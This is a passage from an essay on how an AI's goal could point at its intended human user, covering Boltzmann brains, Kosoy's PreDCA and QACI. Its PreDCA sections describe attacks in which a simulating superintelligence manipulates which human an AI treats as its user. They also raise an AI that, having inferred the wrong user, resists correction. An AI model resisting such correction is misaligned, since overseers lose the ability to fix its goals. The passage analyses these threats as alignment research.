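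Someone who identifies with all her copies can avoid much of this. *Anthropics without Reference Classes* suggests that this view nearly eliminates anthropic reasoning and leaves hypotheses to be judged by their ordinary prior probabilities. The pointer's weights would then express how much the designers care about each copy, and the designers could choose equal weights on moral grounds. Such concern seems a better basis for a goal than a theory of what to expect. The designers would still have to decide whether backup hardware adds a person and how to divide a finite amount of concern among infinitely many people.

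Brewer and colleagues explain equal weights by imagining a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories. If the universe contains N observers, the professor can't predict which of them will be using it. Designers of a pointer likewise don't know which copies they are. The professor's program still works, because it reads the memories of whoever is using it. A formula that only divides weight among copies doesn't connect an AI to the people who switched it on in this way.

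## Can a Boltzmann brain be what the pointer refers to?

Equal counting does worst in a universe that lasts long enough for chance to produce more copies of the researcher than history does. Some cosmologists think our universe may be like this.

### How empty space could make a brain

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of matter look the same on a large scale. Disordered arrangements vastly outnumber ordered ones, so a gas left alone becomes disordered and almost always stays that way. But small regions of order still form by chance. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) gives the probability that entropy drops by ΔS as proportional to e^−ΔS, so small drops are far more common than large ones.

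In the 1890s, Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that everything we see might be a fluctuation in an old universe at thermal equilibrium. But as Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931, chance would produce a physicist surrounded by disorder far more often than a physicist in a galaxy. The smallest fluctuation that can think might be a lone brain.

The idea returned when astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy. If so, matter eventually thins out almost completely, but quantum theory gives the remaining empty space a temperature of about 10^−33 electronvolts. Carroll treats this space as a very cold gas. Making a brain from one gram of protons and neutrons would use up about 10^66 of its particles, so ΔS is about 10^66 and the rate is about e^(−10^66). At this scale it makes no difference whether the rate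 is per second or per year.

He then compares two universes, each the size of our observable universe. The first ends after about 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of our universe, and contains practically no Boltzmann brains. The second lasts about e^(10^122) seconds and contains about e^(10^122) of them. Both have the same number of ordinary observers, which he puts between 10^11 and 10^124. The exact definition of a brain hardly affects the comparison.

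### What the prediction depends on

Carroll says the Boltzmann brain problem arises only if the universe lasts much longer than 10^(10^66) years and has random fluctuations that can produce observers. The standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, arguably meets both conditions.

The first would fail if empty space decayed into a different state soon enough. Bubbles of the new state would have to form at a rate of roughly one per observable universe per present age of the universe, because at a slower rate the space between them would grow faster than they could fill it.

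The second might fail because of quantum mechanics. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space settles into a stationary state in which nothing happens. A detector would register particles there, but empty space contains no detector. Space can settle this way only if it has infinitely many independent quantum states, since a system with finitely many would keep fluctuating. Carroll also describes a rival interpretation on which Boltzmann brains appear in almost any cosmology, even in empty space at zero temperature. If a world-hypothesis generates a quantum state instead of a film, the definition of a formal pointer must specify what it means for a file to exist in that state, which requires choosing between these interpretations.

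Recent papers leave the matter open. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) describes bubble universes with a few normal observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) objects that counting possible states isn't enough, because gravity may make Boltzmann brains more likely near stars and planets. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) claims to find a loophole in the argument that small fluctuations are much more common than large ones. The loophole applies to a universe that repeats itself exactly, where a typical observer would live after a Big Bang.

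Even a firm answer about our universe wouldn't settle whether a pointer can refer to a Boltzmann brain, because the pointer's formula also covers universes made only of random bits.

### How long is the address?

In an endless string of coin flips, a particular pattern of n bits has a 2^−n chance of appearing at any given position, so the first match should appear near position 2^n. Writing down that address takes about n bits, the same as the pattern itself.

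A match could come early, but the chance of finding one in the first 2^(n−k) positions is at most 2^−k. So the chance that an address is 20 bits shorter than usual is at most about one in a million.

Having many matches doesn't help either. Suppose position i gets weight w(i), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, as in UDASSA. Each position matches with probability 2^−n, so the expected weight of all the matches together is

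Σ w(i) × 2^−n ≤ 2^−n.

Even infinitely many chance copies are expected to have no more weight than a single n-bit description. *Boltzmann Brains and Within-model vs. Between-models Probability*, a forum post, considers a universe whose laws take 20 extra bits but which contains 10^100 copies of you. If each copy adds equally to a universe's weight, this universe outweighs a simpler one with a single copy by a factor of about 10^94. Reducing each copy's weight according to the length of its address removes that advantage. The post expresses unease about this reduction because it partly depends on the number of stars, which people usually say is irrelevant to Ockham's razor.

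An ordinary history outweighs the chance copies if it gives a shorter description of the same pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program for random-looking bits takes 50 bits, while our laws and the researcher's location take 900, as in the earlier example. Her writing takes eight bits per character to store, but an ordinary history leaves only two of those bits to chance.

| Record to be matched | Chance occurrence | Ordinary history |
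|---|---|---|
| Random label of 1,000 bits | 1,050 bits | 1,900 bits |
| Label and a million characters of her writing | 8,001,050 bits | 2,001,900 bits |

If the pointer matches both the label and the writing, the ordinary history has a description about six million bits shorter than the Boltzmann alternative. Its description is 850 bits longer if the pointer matches only the label, because the label is a series of coin flips and can't be described more briefly than by listing them. The label alone is therefore no evidence that anybody wrote the file. Designers who rely on description length should also match something with a pattern that a human history would explain.

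The address of a physical brain in empty space is far longer than a description of the brain itself. The first one-gram brain appears after roughly e^(10^66) chances, so its address takes about 10^66 bits, while a list of a brain's synapses might take 10^13 bits.

### Müller's version

In *Law without law*, Müller (2017) builds a theory of physics on one postulate, that universal induction determines the chances of what an observer sees next. The theory represents an observer as a string of bits x, which encodes everything in the observer's memory and present experience.

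Müller imagines a universe with one Bob on a planet and 10^90 Boltzmann brains that happen to contain Bob's state x. Bob on the planet next receives ordinary bits z, while the brains receive strange, disordered bits y. If we count copies, y seems about 10^90 times as likely as z. Müller thinks the count is irrelevant and that we should compare the algorithmic probabilities P(z|x) and P(y|x).

Müller makes the comparison using a locator, a function that reads an observer's state out of a universe. A fairly simple locator finds Bob on the planet. A locator could find a Boltzmann brain by scanning the universe in a simple, random-looking order, but such a scan has only a tiny chance of producing x. It could instead search specifically for x, but then it must contain a description of x, which takes at least K(x) bits, the description length of x. In both cases the planet's locator gets much more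 weight, so Bob should expect z. He concludes that cosmologists can't reject a model merely because it predicts Boltzmann brains.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, reach the same conclusion and argue that the problem doesn't depend on cosmology. Someone who starts by treating every arrangement of matter as equally likely can't learn much, even in an orderly universe with no Boltzmann brains. If she knows only the initial contents of a one-gigabyte memory, her beliefs can never differ from an expectation of total disorder by more than one gigabyte of information. A preference for short programs lets her generalize from what she sees.

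Designers could borrow Müller's approach by asking for the most probable continuation of the researcher's record instead of looking for a copy of her. That should remove the influence of Boltzmann brains, but not that of the simulators in the malign prior argument, whose programs may be short.

### A search that needs no address

Müller's second locator gets little weight because it has to contain x. But the designers of a formal pointer have already written its pattern into the definition. If the definition weights universes only by the length of their laws and accepts the pattern wherever it occurs, it doesn't have to specify where any match is.

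Fluctuations can then collectively outweigh the ordinary researcher, because equal counting gives each of them as much weight as the researcher. The pointer also selects the wrong universe. In the invented example, the output of a 50-bit program for random-looking bits contains every pattern somewhere, and the program gets 2^450 times the weight of our 500-bit laws.

A commenter under the forum post suggests a program equivalent to "find observer #2345671 in universe #3". If finding observers is a simple instruction, the program only needs a number from a list, as in Hutter's estimate for finding one person. The length of that number depends on how the list is ordered. In a universe that begins with a Big Bang, the researcher almost certainly comes before the first fluctuation that matches her, so listing matches by date gives her a short number. QACI also favors early matches. But this doesn't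 help in a universe of random bits, where the first match is noise too.

### A brain, a file or a week

The harm a fluctuation does depends on what the definition requires it to contain. A momentary brain, like any exact copy, is harmless if the AI only reads values from its structure. But if the definition requires it to answer a question, it can't, because it has no keyboard, no air and almost no time.

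The problem is worse for a file. Any large object can fluctuate into existence, including a drive with the right label. Carroll's example is a fluctuated photograph of a birthday party, which would be no evidence that the party took place. By his formula, a one-gram memory chip needs an entropy drop of about 10^66, and a ten-tonne room with a researcher in it needs about 10^73. So for each matching chip in such a room, there would be about e^(10^73) matching chips with nobody near them.

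If the AI works out what those files would contain on Friday, it mostly gets blanks or random bits. Averaging them doesn't recover the researcher's opinion. The sum of a million random ratings typically varies about a thousand times as much as a single rating, so her one real rating couldn't be picked out.

The definition could instead require a long exchange between a person and lasting surroundings. This excludes momentary brains and lone files, but larger fluctuations could still meet the requirement. Producing the whole Earth by fluctuation needs an entropy drop of about 10^94, which is tiny compared with the 10^122 in the exponent of Carroll's long-lived universe. If each copy counts equally, fluctuated Earths would still outnumber ours.

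An Earth that formed by a fluctuation and matched ours in every detail would give the same answers for as long as it lasted. But the definition requires only some of those details to match. Carroll quotes Richard Feynman's observation that if our world were a fluctuation, we would expect disorder wherever we hadn't yet looked. The researcher's record contains little information about most of her brain, so the most common fluctuation that matches the record might contain someone who types the right words but has quite different values.

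### Does the belief undermine itself?

Carroll thinks we can't reject all this, as many people would, just because it seems obvious that we aren't Boltzmann brains. In a universe dominated by fluctuations, most observers with exactly our memories and surroundings are fluctuations, and they would also say they obviously aren't Boltzmann brains.

Carroll's own objection is that the belief is cognitively unstable. If you use physics to conclude that you are probably a fluctuation, you must also conclude that your knowledge of physics probably arose by chance, which leaves you no reason to trust the argument. Carroll recommends giving theories with this consequence a prior probability of zero, or close to it. *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017) accepts this instability but argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject such theories.

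Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, accepts that you shouldn't conclude you are probably a Boltzmann brain, but thinks a more serious worry remains. Suppose you seem to remember overwhelming scientific evidence that most brains like yours are Boltzmann brains. There are three possibilities:

- Most of them are.
- The evidence is real, but it has misled the scientists.
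- You are wrong about what the scientists found, perhaps because of a dream or an elaborate hoax.

On the first possibility, you should think you are probably a Boltzmann brain, at least under equal counting. The third also gives you reason to distrust much of what you believe. To keep trusting yourself, you would have to choose the second, which gets harder as the apparent evidence gets stronger. Pittard concedes that the present evidence is too weak to make it much harder.

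This seems to improve on the usual sceptical argument, but Pittard and Carroll are both concerned with what people should believe. As with simulators, correct beliefs wouldn't fix the goal. An AI could be certain that it lives on an ordinary Earth and still have a goal that refers mostly to fluctuations.

Designers could write Carroll's rule into the formula by giving no weight to universes where fluctuations dominate. But if our universe is one of them, the rule would also exclude the intended humans.

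It would be safer to keep the universe and exclude the fluctuations in it. Carroll considers a similar move for beliefs, where we assume that we are among the observers with a real, orderly past. He says this "seems like cheating", because nobody can check it from the inside. This objection has little force against a definition, which can require an orderly past without anyone having evidence of it. If the designers were fluctuations, the pointer would not refer to them, but they would probably have dissolved before they could switch on the AI.

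The condition would have to trace the file back to the person who typed it, and that person back to a low-entropy early universe. There is no agreed mathematical statement of this condition, but it could use a difference that Carroll mentions. A camera's memory normally matches the scene in front of the camera, while the memory of a camera that fluctuates into existence is unlikely to match anything around it. A fluctuation large enough to include a whole Big Bang would still meet the condition, but the people in it would have evolved and typed their files as we did, so they would be much like the inhabitants of a distant duplicate region.

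## Can causal closeness to the AI pick out the intended humans?

Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) traces the AI's history instead of a file's. The AI looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing, works out which of them is its user, and acts on what that user values. Only something that played a part in the AI's history can pass this test, whereas a matching file can turn up by chance. The proposal is an attempt to formalize something like Putnam's causal constraint on reference.

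In the running example, the researcher now helps to build the AI and sits at its keyboard when it starts on Friday. Nobody asks her to rate anything. The AI infers her utility function from how she behaved before it started, so it has nothing to gain by changing her mind afterwards.

### Which programs does the universe run?

PreDCA has to find the researcher and the AI inside a world-hypothesis. It does this with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel that treats both agents as programs. The AI's program, for example, takes everything the AI has observed and done so far and returns its next action.

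"Infra-Bayesian" describes how the theory handles uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns one probability to each event. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability distributions, and it chooses the action whose worst-case result across that set is best. This lets it represent Knightian uncertainty, where it doesn't know which probability to use.

A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about physics and about what every program would output. The bridge transform is a mathematical operation that determines from this belief which programs the universe runs. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains informally that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

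Suppose a program returns 0 or 1, and the AI has no idea which. A lamp in the lab lights up with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The two predictions overlap by

min(0.9, 0.2) + min(0.1, 0.8) = 0.3.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proves that, in a case like this, the probability that the universe isn't running the program is at most the size of the overlap, so the probability that it is running the program is at least 0.7. If the lamp always matched the output, there would be no overlap, and the universe would certainly be running the program.

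The bound is one-sided because the transform can establish that a program runs but can't rule it out. A closer look at the world might reveal a microscopic process that runs it. The transform also requires the agent to be uncertain about the program's outputs. An agent that is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 has no alternative to compare, so the transform implies that the universe is running the sum regardless of what is physically happening.

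The AI finds itself in the same way. It knows its own source code, so it can check whether, under a given hypothesis, the world depends on what that code does with the inputs it has received. The hypothesis therefore doesn't need a bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel think simulators gain their advantage under older theories by making their own bridge rules simple.

Simulators could still benefit from simpler laws. In the earlier invented example, the simulating universe's laws were 50 bits shorter than ours, which alone would give it 2^50 times the weight. PreDCA therefore needs another way to deal with simulators.

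In his critique of PreDCA, Martín Soto points out that the transform actually detects which outputs the universe has information about. For example, one program might search for a contradiction in a theory while another searches for a proof that the theory is consistent. Their answers are linked, so a universe that runs only the first would also look different if the second had a different answer.

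He asks how the AI could then distinguish a bare search from one that simulates a human, shocks him if it finds a contradiction, and reports whether he screams. Kosoy answers that a real or simulated human produces many other outputs, and a universe with only the bare search contains no information about those outputs. This seems right, and it helps a pointer, because a process that shares only one bit of the researcher's behaviour won't count as her. A functionally equivalent process does count as her, which Kosoy accepts.

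### One program, however many copies

The transform represents whether a program runs on certain inputs, but not how many times. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies doesn't matter and isn't well defined, because there is no clear point at which one copy becomes two. Backup hardware raised the same puzzle earlier. The theory does distinguish between copies with different inputs. For example, if a universe runs the AI in both a red room and a green room, those are two separate facts.

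This removes much of the trouble with duplicates. The museum's 1,000 perfect reconstructions run the same program on the same inputs as the original researcher, so they can't take 99.9 percent of the weight away from her. Boltzmann brains can't outnumber her either. A distant duplicate becomes a separate case once her inputs differ from the original's, but this hardly matters if the AI reads only the values the two shared before then.

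The drawback comes when the AI acts on those values, because the theory makes value depend on which computations the universe runs. If a distant duplicate is already living the same healthy life as the researcher, keeping the nearby researcher healthy adds nothing. Bostrom's objection to counting identical experiences only once seems to apply here too, since in a large enough universe nothing the AI did would add or remove anything it values.

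The theory also restricts what an agent can want. The transform can never rule out that a program is running, and the agent plans for the worst case, so an agent that dreaded some computation would always have to assume it was already running. To avoid this, the theory requires that running more computations never makes things worse. Kosoy illustrates this monotonicity principle with an agent that cares only about experiencing a red room and a green room. If L is its loss, or how bad an outcome is for it, then

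L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both),

and the same holds for green. The destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world full of misery can't make things worse overall.

Many people would disagree, and the researcher may be one of them. If she would rather a world of torment didn't exist, the theory has no utility function that expresses her wish, so PreDCA might find the right person and still give the AI the wrong values. When a reader asked how the framework could then model humans, Kosoy replied that, in short, she didn't know. She calls this the strongest objection to the theory and says every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange.

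### Who could have prevented the AI?

Let G be the AI and H another agent. H is a precursor of G in a hypothesis if there is some policy σ (a complete rule for how to act) such that G's source code would not run if H followed σ.

Many agents meet this condition, including the researcher, who could have refused to write the code, and her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable. Even distant aliens might qualify if they could have invaded Earth long ago.

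The definition has a technical problem if a hypothesis states that the researcher builds the AI. Supposing that she doesn't build it contradicts the hypothesis, which leaves nothing to compare. Kosoy suggests also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that aren't much more complex and leave open whether the researcher builds the AI, and calls the results "soft counterfactuals".

An agent that exists only because of something the AI does can't be a precursor. Otherwise, the AI could create an obliging new agent and treat it as the user.

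The test also handles some simulations that cause trouble for the simplicity rule. Suppose a hypothesis contains the original research team and, centuries later, historians who simulate it. The historians aren't precursors, because the original AI would still have run if they had done something else. A researcher on the team is a precursor, because she and her simulated copy are the same program, and if that program had refused to build the AI, the historians would have had no AI to reconstruct. This holds however short the simulation's address is.

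But the definition, taken literally, requires that H be able to stop G from running anywhere. In a large enough universe, an unrelated team might write exactly the same code, or simulators might come across it while running every possible program. No single agent could then have prevented every instance, so no agent would count as a precursor. The definition could instead require only that H be able to stop G from running on the inputs it has actually received. This would exclude most accidental instances, but not a computer that runs every program on every input.

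### Scoring an agent and inferring its goal

The precursor test applies to programs, and infinitely many programs could produce the behaviour that the AI attributes to the researcher. PreDCA chooses the one that is most like an agent. For a program H and a candidate utility function U, it calculates

g(H | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(H*)], with π drawn at random from ξ.

H* is the policy H actually follows. U(π) is the utility that would result if H followed policy π instead. ξ is a baseline distribution over policies, so the formula measures how rarely a random policy does at least as well as H. If one policy in a million does, g is about 20 bits.

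This number alone would make almost anything an agent, since a table is extremely good at being exactly the table it is. PreDCA therefore subtracts the description length K(U) of the utility function, which gives a score of g(H | U) − K(U). The same trade-off determines how probable it is that H has a particular utility function:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^−K(U) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(H*)].

Each extra bit of score doubles the probability of that utility function.

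For example, suppose the researcher takes a piece of fruit 20 times from a bowl that always offers 16 kinds, of which 8 are red. She always takes a red one but varies the kind. If ξ makes every sequence of choices equally likely, the calculation might look like this, with invented description lengths:

| Candidate utility function | g | K(U) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red fruit | 20 | 8 | 12 |
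| Take exactly these 20 pieces in this order | 80 | 90 | −10 |

The second function fits her behaviour more closely, but it takes more extra bits to describe than its better fit saves. The first function is therefore 2^22, or about four million, times as probable.

One commenter on PreDCA worries that this advantage disappears with enough data. The utility function "do exactly what this brain would do" has a fixed length, while its g grows by four bits with every piece of fruit. If describing the brain takes 10^9 bits, this function overtakes "take red fruit" after about 3 × 10^8 choices. The AI would then conclude that the researcher wants only to behave as she does.

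Kosoy and Appel suggest making ξ a simplicity prior, which seems to answer this. A random policy would then imitate the brain with probability roughly 2^−K, where K is the brain's description length. So g could be at most about K, and the brain-copying function would score about zero.

"Take red fruit" would also score low, because always taking red fruit is a short policy. Goals that are easy to state but hard to achieve, such as winning at chess, would score high. The baseline would have to limit computing time too, because otherwise a short program could search for the best policy by brute force and make any achievement look easy.

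### The nearest agent

All this could still leave the AI serving every human who ever lived, and perhaps some earlier hominids. Kosoy proposes a measure of causal closeness to single out the user.

The AI considers how much another agent's later observations would reveal about a random action if the AI took one at some moment. This amount is the mutual information between the action and the observations, which is the uncertainty about the action, in bits, minus the uncertainty that remains once the observations are known. If the AI displays one of 16 equally likely symbols, the uncertainty is 4 bits. A researcher who can read the screen receives all 4 bits. A colleague next door who only hears a printer, which starts for half of the symbols, receives 1 bit, and someone with no contact receives none.

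The points this influence reaches form a "causal cone" that spreads out from the AI's beginning. A second cone extends back from a later moment t on the AI's timeline and contains everything that could have influenced the AI by then. To find this second cone, the AI imagines that the other agent acts at random and measures what its own observations would reveal about those actions. An agent in both cones has been influenced by the AI and has had time to influence it in return. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor who completes this round trip earliest.

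The round trip takes perhaps a second for the researcher and at least 200 years for aliens 100 light-years away. A research team so far away that light can't travel there and back can never complete it.

The researcher may see every symbol the AI displays, but the AI's sensors can't register every signal in her brain. Kosoy therefore suggests fixing t so that only the user should have had time for the round trip, then selecting the agent with the strongest connection.

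### When the AI is inside a simulation

Under one hypothesis, Mu, the alien superintelligence from the malign prior argument, simulates the lab, which exists nowhere else. Mu could have switched off its computer, so Mu is a precursor. The simulated researcher is one too, because she could have refused to build the AI. Causation alone doesn't exclude the simulators, who have more control over whether this AI exists than anyone in the lab.

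Kosoy's original proposal uses this control to detect them. The AI examines the precursors in each hypothesis and discards the whole hypothesis if any of them is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Mu has to run the simulation to carry out the attack, which makes Mu a precursor.

She suggests a rough classifier that sorts precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant. It could use their agency scores, the computing resources available to them, a basic model of humans from neuroscience, and what people know about other AIs. The irrelevant class is for non-humans that belong to the AI's past even if there is no simulation. The AI then combines the utility functions of the benign precursors in the remaining hypotheses. It could put them on a common scale, or use a voting procedure that weights each hypothesis by its prior.

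This seems a better test than asking whether the humans are inside a computer. It would also catch simulators who rebuilt the whole planet out of ordinary matter, as in Wei Dai's example, because they too could have chosen not to build it.

But the classifier is hard to get right, because it must discard Mu while ignoring aliens who merely could have invaded, and both are intelligent non-human precursors. It would also admit human simulators from another universe. Soto doubts that a rough model of human thinking would stop attackers, who could be made to resemble humans very closely.

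If Mu is simulating us, the rule discards the true hypothesis, and the AI would act for the humans in the remaining hypotheses. This may do little harm if those humans share our values, but the AI would no longer account for its actual situation.

### Can simulators come closer than the user?

Kosoy later told Soto that she no longer thought the model of human cognition or the pruning of hypotheses was necessary, because causal closeness might be mostly sufficient to pick out the user. Under the revised rule, every agent within a certain threshold of causal closeness to the AI counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that has no user or more than one.

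Soto suggested that Mu could make itself look causally closer to the AI than the researcher is. It could slow down the simulation to read the AI's output before the simulated researcher saw it, then respond through microscopic changes in what the AI perceives. This might place Mu inside the threshold and leave the researcher outside.

Kosoy replied that it couldn't do the last of these. The simulation has to match what the AI observes, or the evidence will refute it. The AI observes the researcher responding to its outputs, so Mu has to compute the whole loop in which she and the AI respond to each other, and it can't make this loop less tight than it is in reality.

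Soto objected that the AI is uncertain about some details, such as what happens in parts of the researcher's brain, so Mu could add small delays there. Kosoy answered that a slightly slower researcher would still be inside the threshold, and Soto accepted this.

The rule has four possible outcomes:

| | Researcher inside the threshold | Researcher outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Mu inside | Two users, so the AI discards the hypothesis | Mu becomes the user |
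| Mu outside | The researcher is the user | No user, so the AI discards the hypothesis |

If Kosoy is right, Mu can't produce either outcome in the right-hand column. However fast it reads the AI's output, it can only get its own hypothesis discarded. This defence is more convincing than the classifier because the AI doesn't have to recognise what sort of being Mu is.

Mu might try to avoid computing the loop by playing back a recording of the researcher. The recording would match what the AI actually sees, but it wouldn't change if the AI acted differently. If Mu made the recording by running the researcher and the AI together, the loop still exists in Mu's universe. If the hypothesis instead includes her responses as stored data, it gets longer with every sentence she types and so loses weight.

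Kosoy was more concerned about a coarse simulation that reproduces what the AI can see of the researcher without running anything that counts as an agent. The researcher would then fall outside the threshold, and Mu could become the only user. Kosoy suggested that the theory might have to accept "coarse-grained agents" as possible users, or that any imitation good enough to fool the AI might have to contain a real agent with similar goals. She thought settling this would probably take more mathematics.

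The threshold also has to suit the real lab. If two researchers work at the keyboard together, both may fall inside it, and the AI would discard the true hypothesis. The designers need a threshold loose enough to tolerate small delays but strict enough to admit only one person.

Even if all this works, the reply only concerns how closely the researcher is connected to the AI. Mu could simulate a researcher who types the same words just as quickly but has slightly different values, and she would pass the causal test. Soto raised a version of this worry, in which a hypothesis misrepresents the human in exactly the respects that affect the AI's choices. The AI's preference for simple utility functions limits Mu, since the goal the AI infers for the researcher has to explain her behaviour simply. But behaviour rarely determines all of someone's values, and Mu could choose the alterations that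 benefit it most.

Kosoy answers such attacks with a conjecture modeled on a theorem by Robert Aumann, who proved that two people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. Kosoy thinks the beliefs of the AI and its user may similarly converge if the two live in the same universe, have no privileged position in it, can each see what the other sees, and start from compatible priors. If so, the user should also take seriously any simulation hypothesis that the AI takes seriously, and that hypothesis would still identify her as the user.

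She adds that the theorem might also require the two to have similar utility functions. This would be circular, since the purpose of PreDCA is to give the AI the user's utility function. She hopes the circularity might resolve favourably, much as certain programs can cooperate by proving things about each other, but concedes that it might make the result a "useless tautology". A human researcher is also unlikely to meet the other conditions, since humans see much less than the AI does and don't weigh hypotheses by program length.

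Soto doubted that any procedure designed by humans could remove every attack from such a vast space of hypotheses. Kosoy replied that cryptographers have protocols that resist every possible attack, provided certain assumptions hold. This is a fair reply to the claim that the variety of attacks makes defence impossible. But cryptographers can prove that their protocols are secure under those assumptions, while Kosoy's arguments about PreDCA are still informal.

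### Kosoy's doubts and later versions

Kosoy's first concern about her original proposal was that the definition of a precursor might have major conceptual holes. She also had no concrete plan for the classifier, which would need contributions from outside computer science.

Kosoy's third concern was that once the AI is confident about who its precursors are, it will defer to its users only as far as the inferred utility function requires. If it has settled on the wrong user, the mistake would be hard to correct, because the AI would not be serving the researcher who objects. She hopes that tools for understanding what is going on inside the AI would reduce this danger.

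*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) renames PreDCA "Physicalist Superimitation" and calls it a hypothesized protocol. Kosoy's group, CORAL, now works on computational superimitation (COSI), which, to judge by its name, continues the same research. One critic hoped that COSI's developers wouldn't decide on their own that they had solved the problem and start building. Kosoy replied that she does hope to build a superintelligence based on COSI or a successor, but only after the theory is much more developed and researchers have extensively validated its assumptions.

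In her work on learning in infra-Bayesian physicalism, she writes that an agent can't, in general, learn which hypothesis about the physical universe is true, because some experiments are traps whose consequences it can't undo. It can instead learn about computable mathematics and use this to approximate the plan its prior recommends. Even with more evidence, then, the prior would keep much of its influence, including over how much weight the real researcher gets compared with Mu's altered version.

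## How does QACI, a proposal written out in full, locate its humans?

QACI searches for a file, whereas PreDCA searches for a program that behaves like an agent. QACI defines its search mathematically, except for a few components that it only describes in words. Leake took from PreDCA the idea of consulting the user as they were before the AI started, but considers a file less abstract than an agent and easier to give guarantees about.

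### A question that nobody asked

In QACI, the file contains only random bits instead of the running example's typed question. On Monday a computer fills the file with a random string q of at least 2^31 bits (about 268 megabytes), and the researcher reads it at once. It will look like noise, so she will do nothing. If it contained a readable question, she would spend about a week on an answer and save it in a second file, r.

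The AI's goal depends on what she would have written if the file had contained another string, q′. For q′, Leake and Persson suggest a request such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the right length. The definition treats her answer as a mathematical expression that gives every available action a score between 0 and 1. The AI picks one action and halts. Leake expects that action to build and launch a better AI.

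A week isn't long to decide what a powerful AI should do, so she may answer with an expression that sends her another question, with notes from the previous week attached. She can chain many weeks together this way, and run several in parallel in case one goes wrong (Leake's example is a researcher hit by a truck). Her expressions can also contain calculations that no real computer could finish.

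If two billion supposedly random bits spelled out a request in English during such a week, she would sensibly suspect a prank, so the team has to agree beforehand to answer anyway. She might also work out that she exists mainly in an AI's reasoning about what she would have done. One of Leake's characters worries that this realization could drive her mad, and another claims that she herself would cope.

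### The weight of a candidate

The formula compares candidates, each of which is a universe together with places in it for three records. One record is q. The other two, μ₁ and μ₂, are large files called observations, which the designers save before and after q respectively. A candidate's weight is

P(α) × P(ξ) × Loc(μ₁) × Loc(μ₂) × Loc(q), provided that q comes before μ₂.

Here α is the universe's starting state, ξ is a set of shared instructions for reading files, and Loc measures how easily a record can be found. Within each candidate, the formula then searches for answers to q′ and rescales their weights to add up to 1. Leake does this so that a candidate doesn't lose weight because its answer is hard to find. The drawback is that a place where signed answers arise only by accident has as much influence as one where a researcher wrote them.

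### Starting states and steps

In QACI, every universe runs on a quantum Turing machine. An ordinary Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes a tape one cell at a time, and the quantum version can be in a superposition of many tapes. Leake chose a quantum machine because an ordinary one might take exponentially long to compute a universe like ours. A world-state ω consists of one complete tape, the machine's internal state and its position on the tape. After n steps from α, each world-state has a Born weight s(n, ω). Leake and Persson expect the world-states of a quantum universe to correspond to Everett branches.

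The formula treats the starting tape, which contains the program, as a binary number N and gives it a weight proportional to 1/(N + 1)². For example, if only cells 0 and 2 contain 1s, then N = 1 + 4 = 5 and the weight is proportional to 1/36. A program that takes up L cells makes N about 2^L, so its weight is about 2^(−2L). Each extra bit therefore divides the weight by four, compared with two under the universal prior.

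Leake and Persson suggest similarly squaring the weights of the programs that find files, which widens the gap in weight between universes. In the earlier invented example, the simulating universe's 10-bit lead would become a factor of about a million instead of 1,024.

Steps also have weights. Step n gets

w(n) ≈ 0.61 / (n + 1)²,

which gives 61 percent to step 0, 15 percent to step 1 and 7 percent to step 2. Each doubling of the time costs two bits, compared with one under the speed prior. Leake rejected weights that halve with every step because they would make any world that takes long to compute practically nonexistent. If our world takes 10^100 steps, the quadratic rule costs it about 664 bits, while halving would cost it 10^100 bits. Leake admits that the exponent 2 is just a simple choice that works.

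The formula then has to express that one world-state lies in the future of another. Up to a constant, it uses

F(ω₁, ω₂) = Σ w(n₁) × w(n₂) × s(n₁, ω₁) × s(n₁ + n₂, ω₂),

summed over n₁, the date of ω₁, and n₂, the delay before ω₂.

Both Born weights come from runs that start at α, so F checks that ω₂ occurs later than ω₁ but not that it developed from ω₁. F can therefore accept an ω₂ in a completely different branch. The obvious repair is to start the second run from ω₁. Leake doesn't claim to be very confident in this part of the mathematics and would like someone who knows more physics to examine it.

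### Taking the file out and putting another in

Loc uses two programs, f and g. The program f splits a world-state into the file's contents, b, and everything else, τ. The program g builds a world-state from τ and any contents of the same length as b. For example, if the file contains 1011, then f returns 1011 and τ, and g(0001, τ) is a world-state with 0001 in the file.

For every possible string b″, applying f to g(b″, τ) must return b″ and τ. This rules out a program that stores the file's contents and returns them regardless of the state of the world, because it would still return the old contents after g had inserted new ones.

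For a pair that passes, Loc multiplies the following:

- the simplicity of f and g, given ξ;
- the weight δ(ω) of the world-state in which they find the file;
- the average, over all replacements b′, of SimilarPasts(ω, g(b′, τ)) divided by the total running time of the two programs.

Loc measures the simplicity of f and g together, so instructions that they share count only once. Similarly, ξ holds instructions that are shared across different files, so those also count only once. If reading a laptop's memory out of raw physics takes 300 bits, for example, ξ lets the formula count those bits once instead of once for each of the four files it looks for. Each search then adds only a date and a range of memory. One of Leake's characters suggests letting the programs use the contents of the observations too. Another points out that the programs could then return those contents without finding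 them anywhere in the world.

For each pair f and g, Loc keeps only the matching world-states with the greatest weight in δ. This is supposed to select the match closest in time. If an AI later makes a billion copies of the file, a program that finds both the copies and the original should count only the original.

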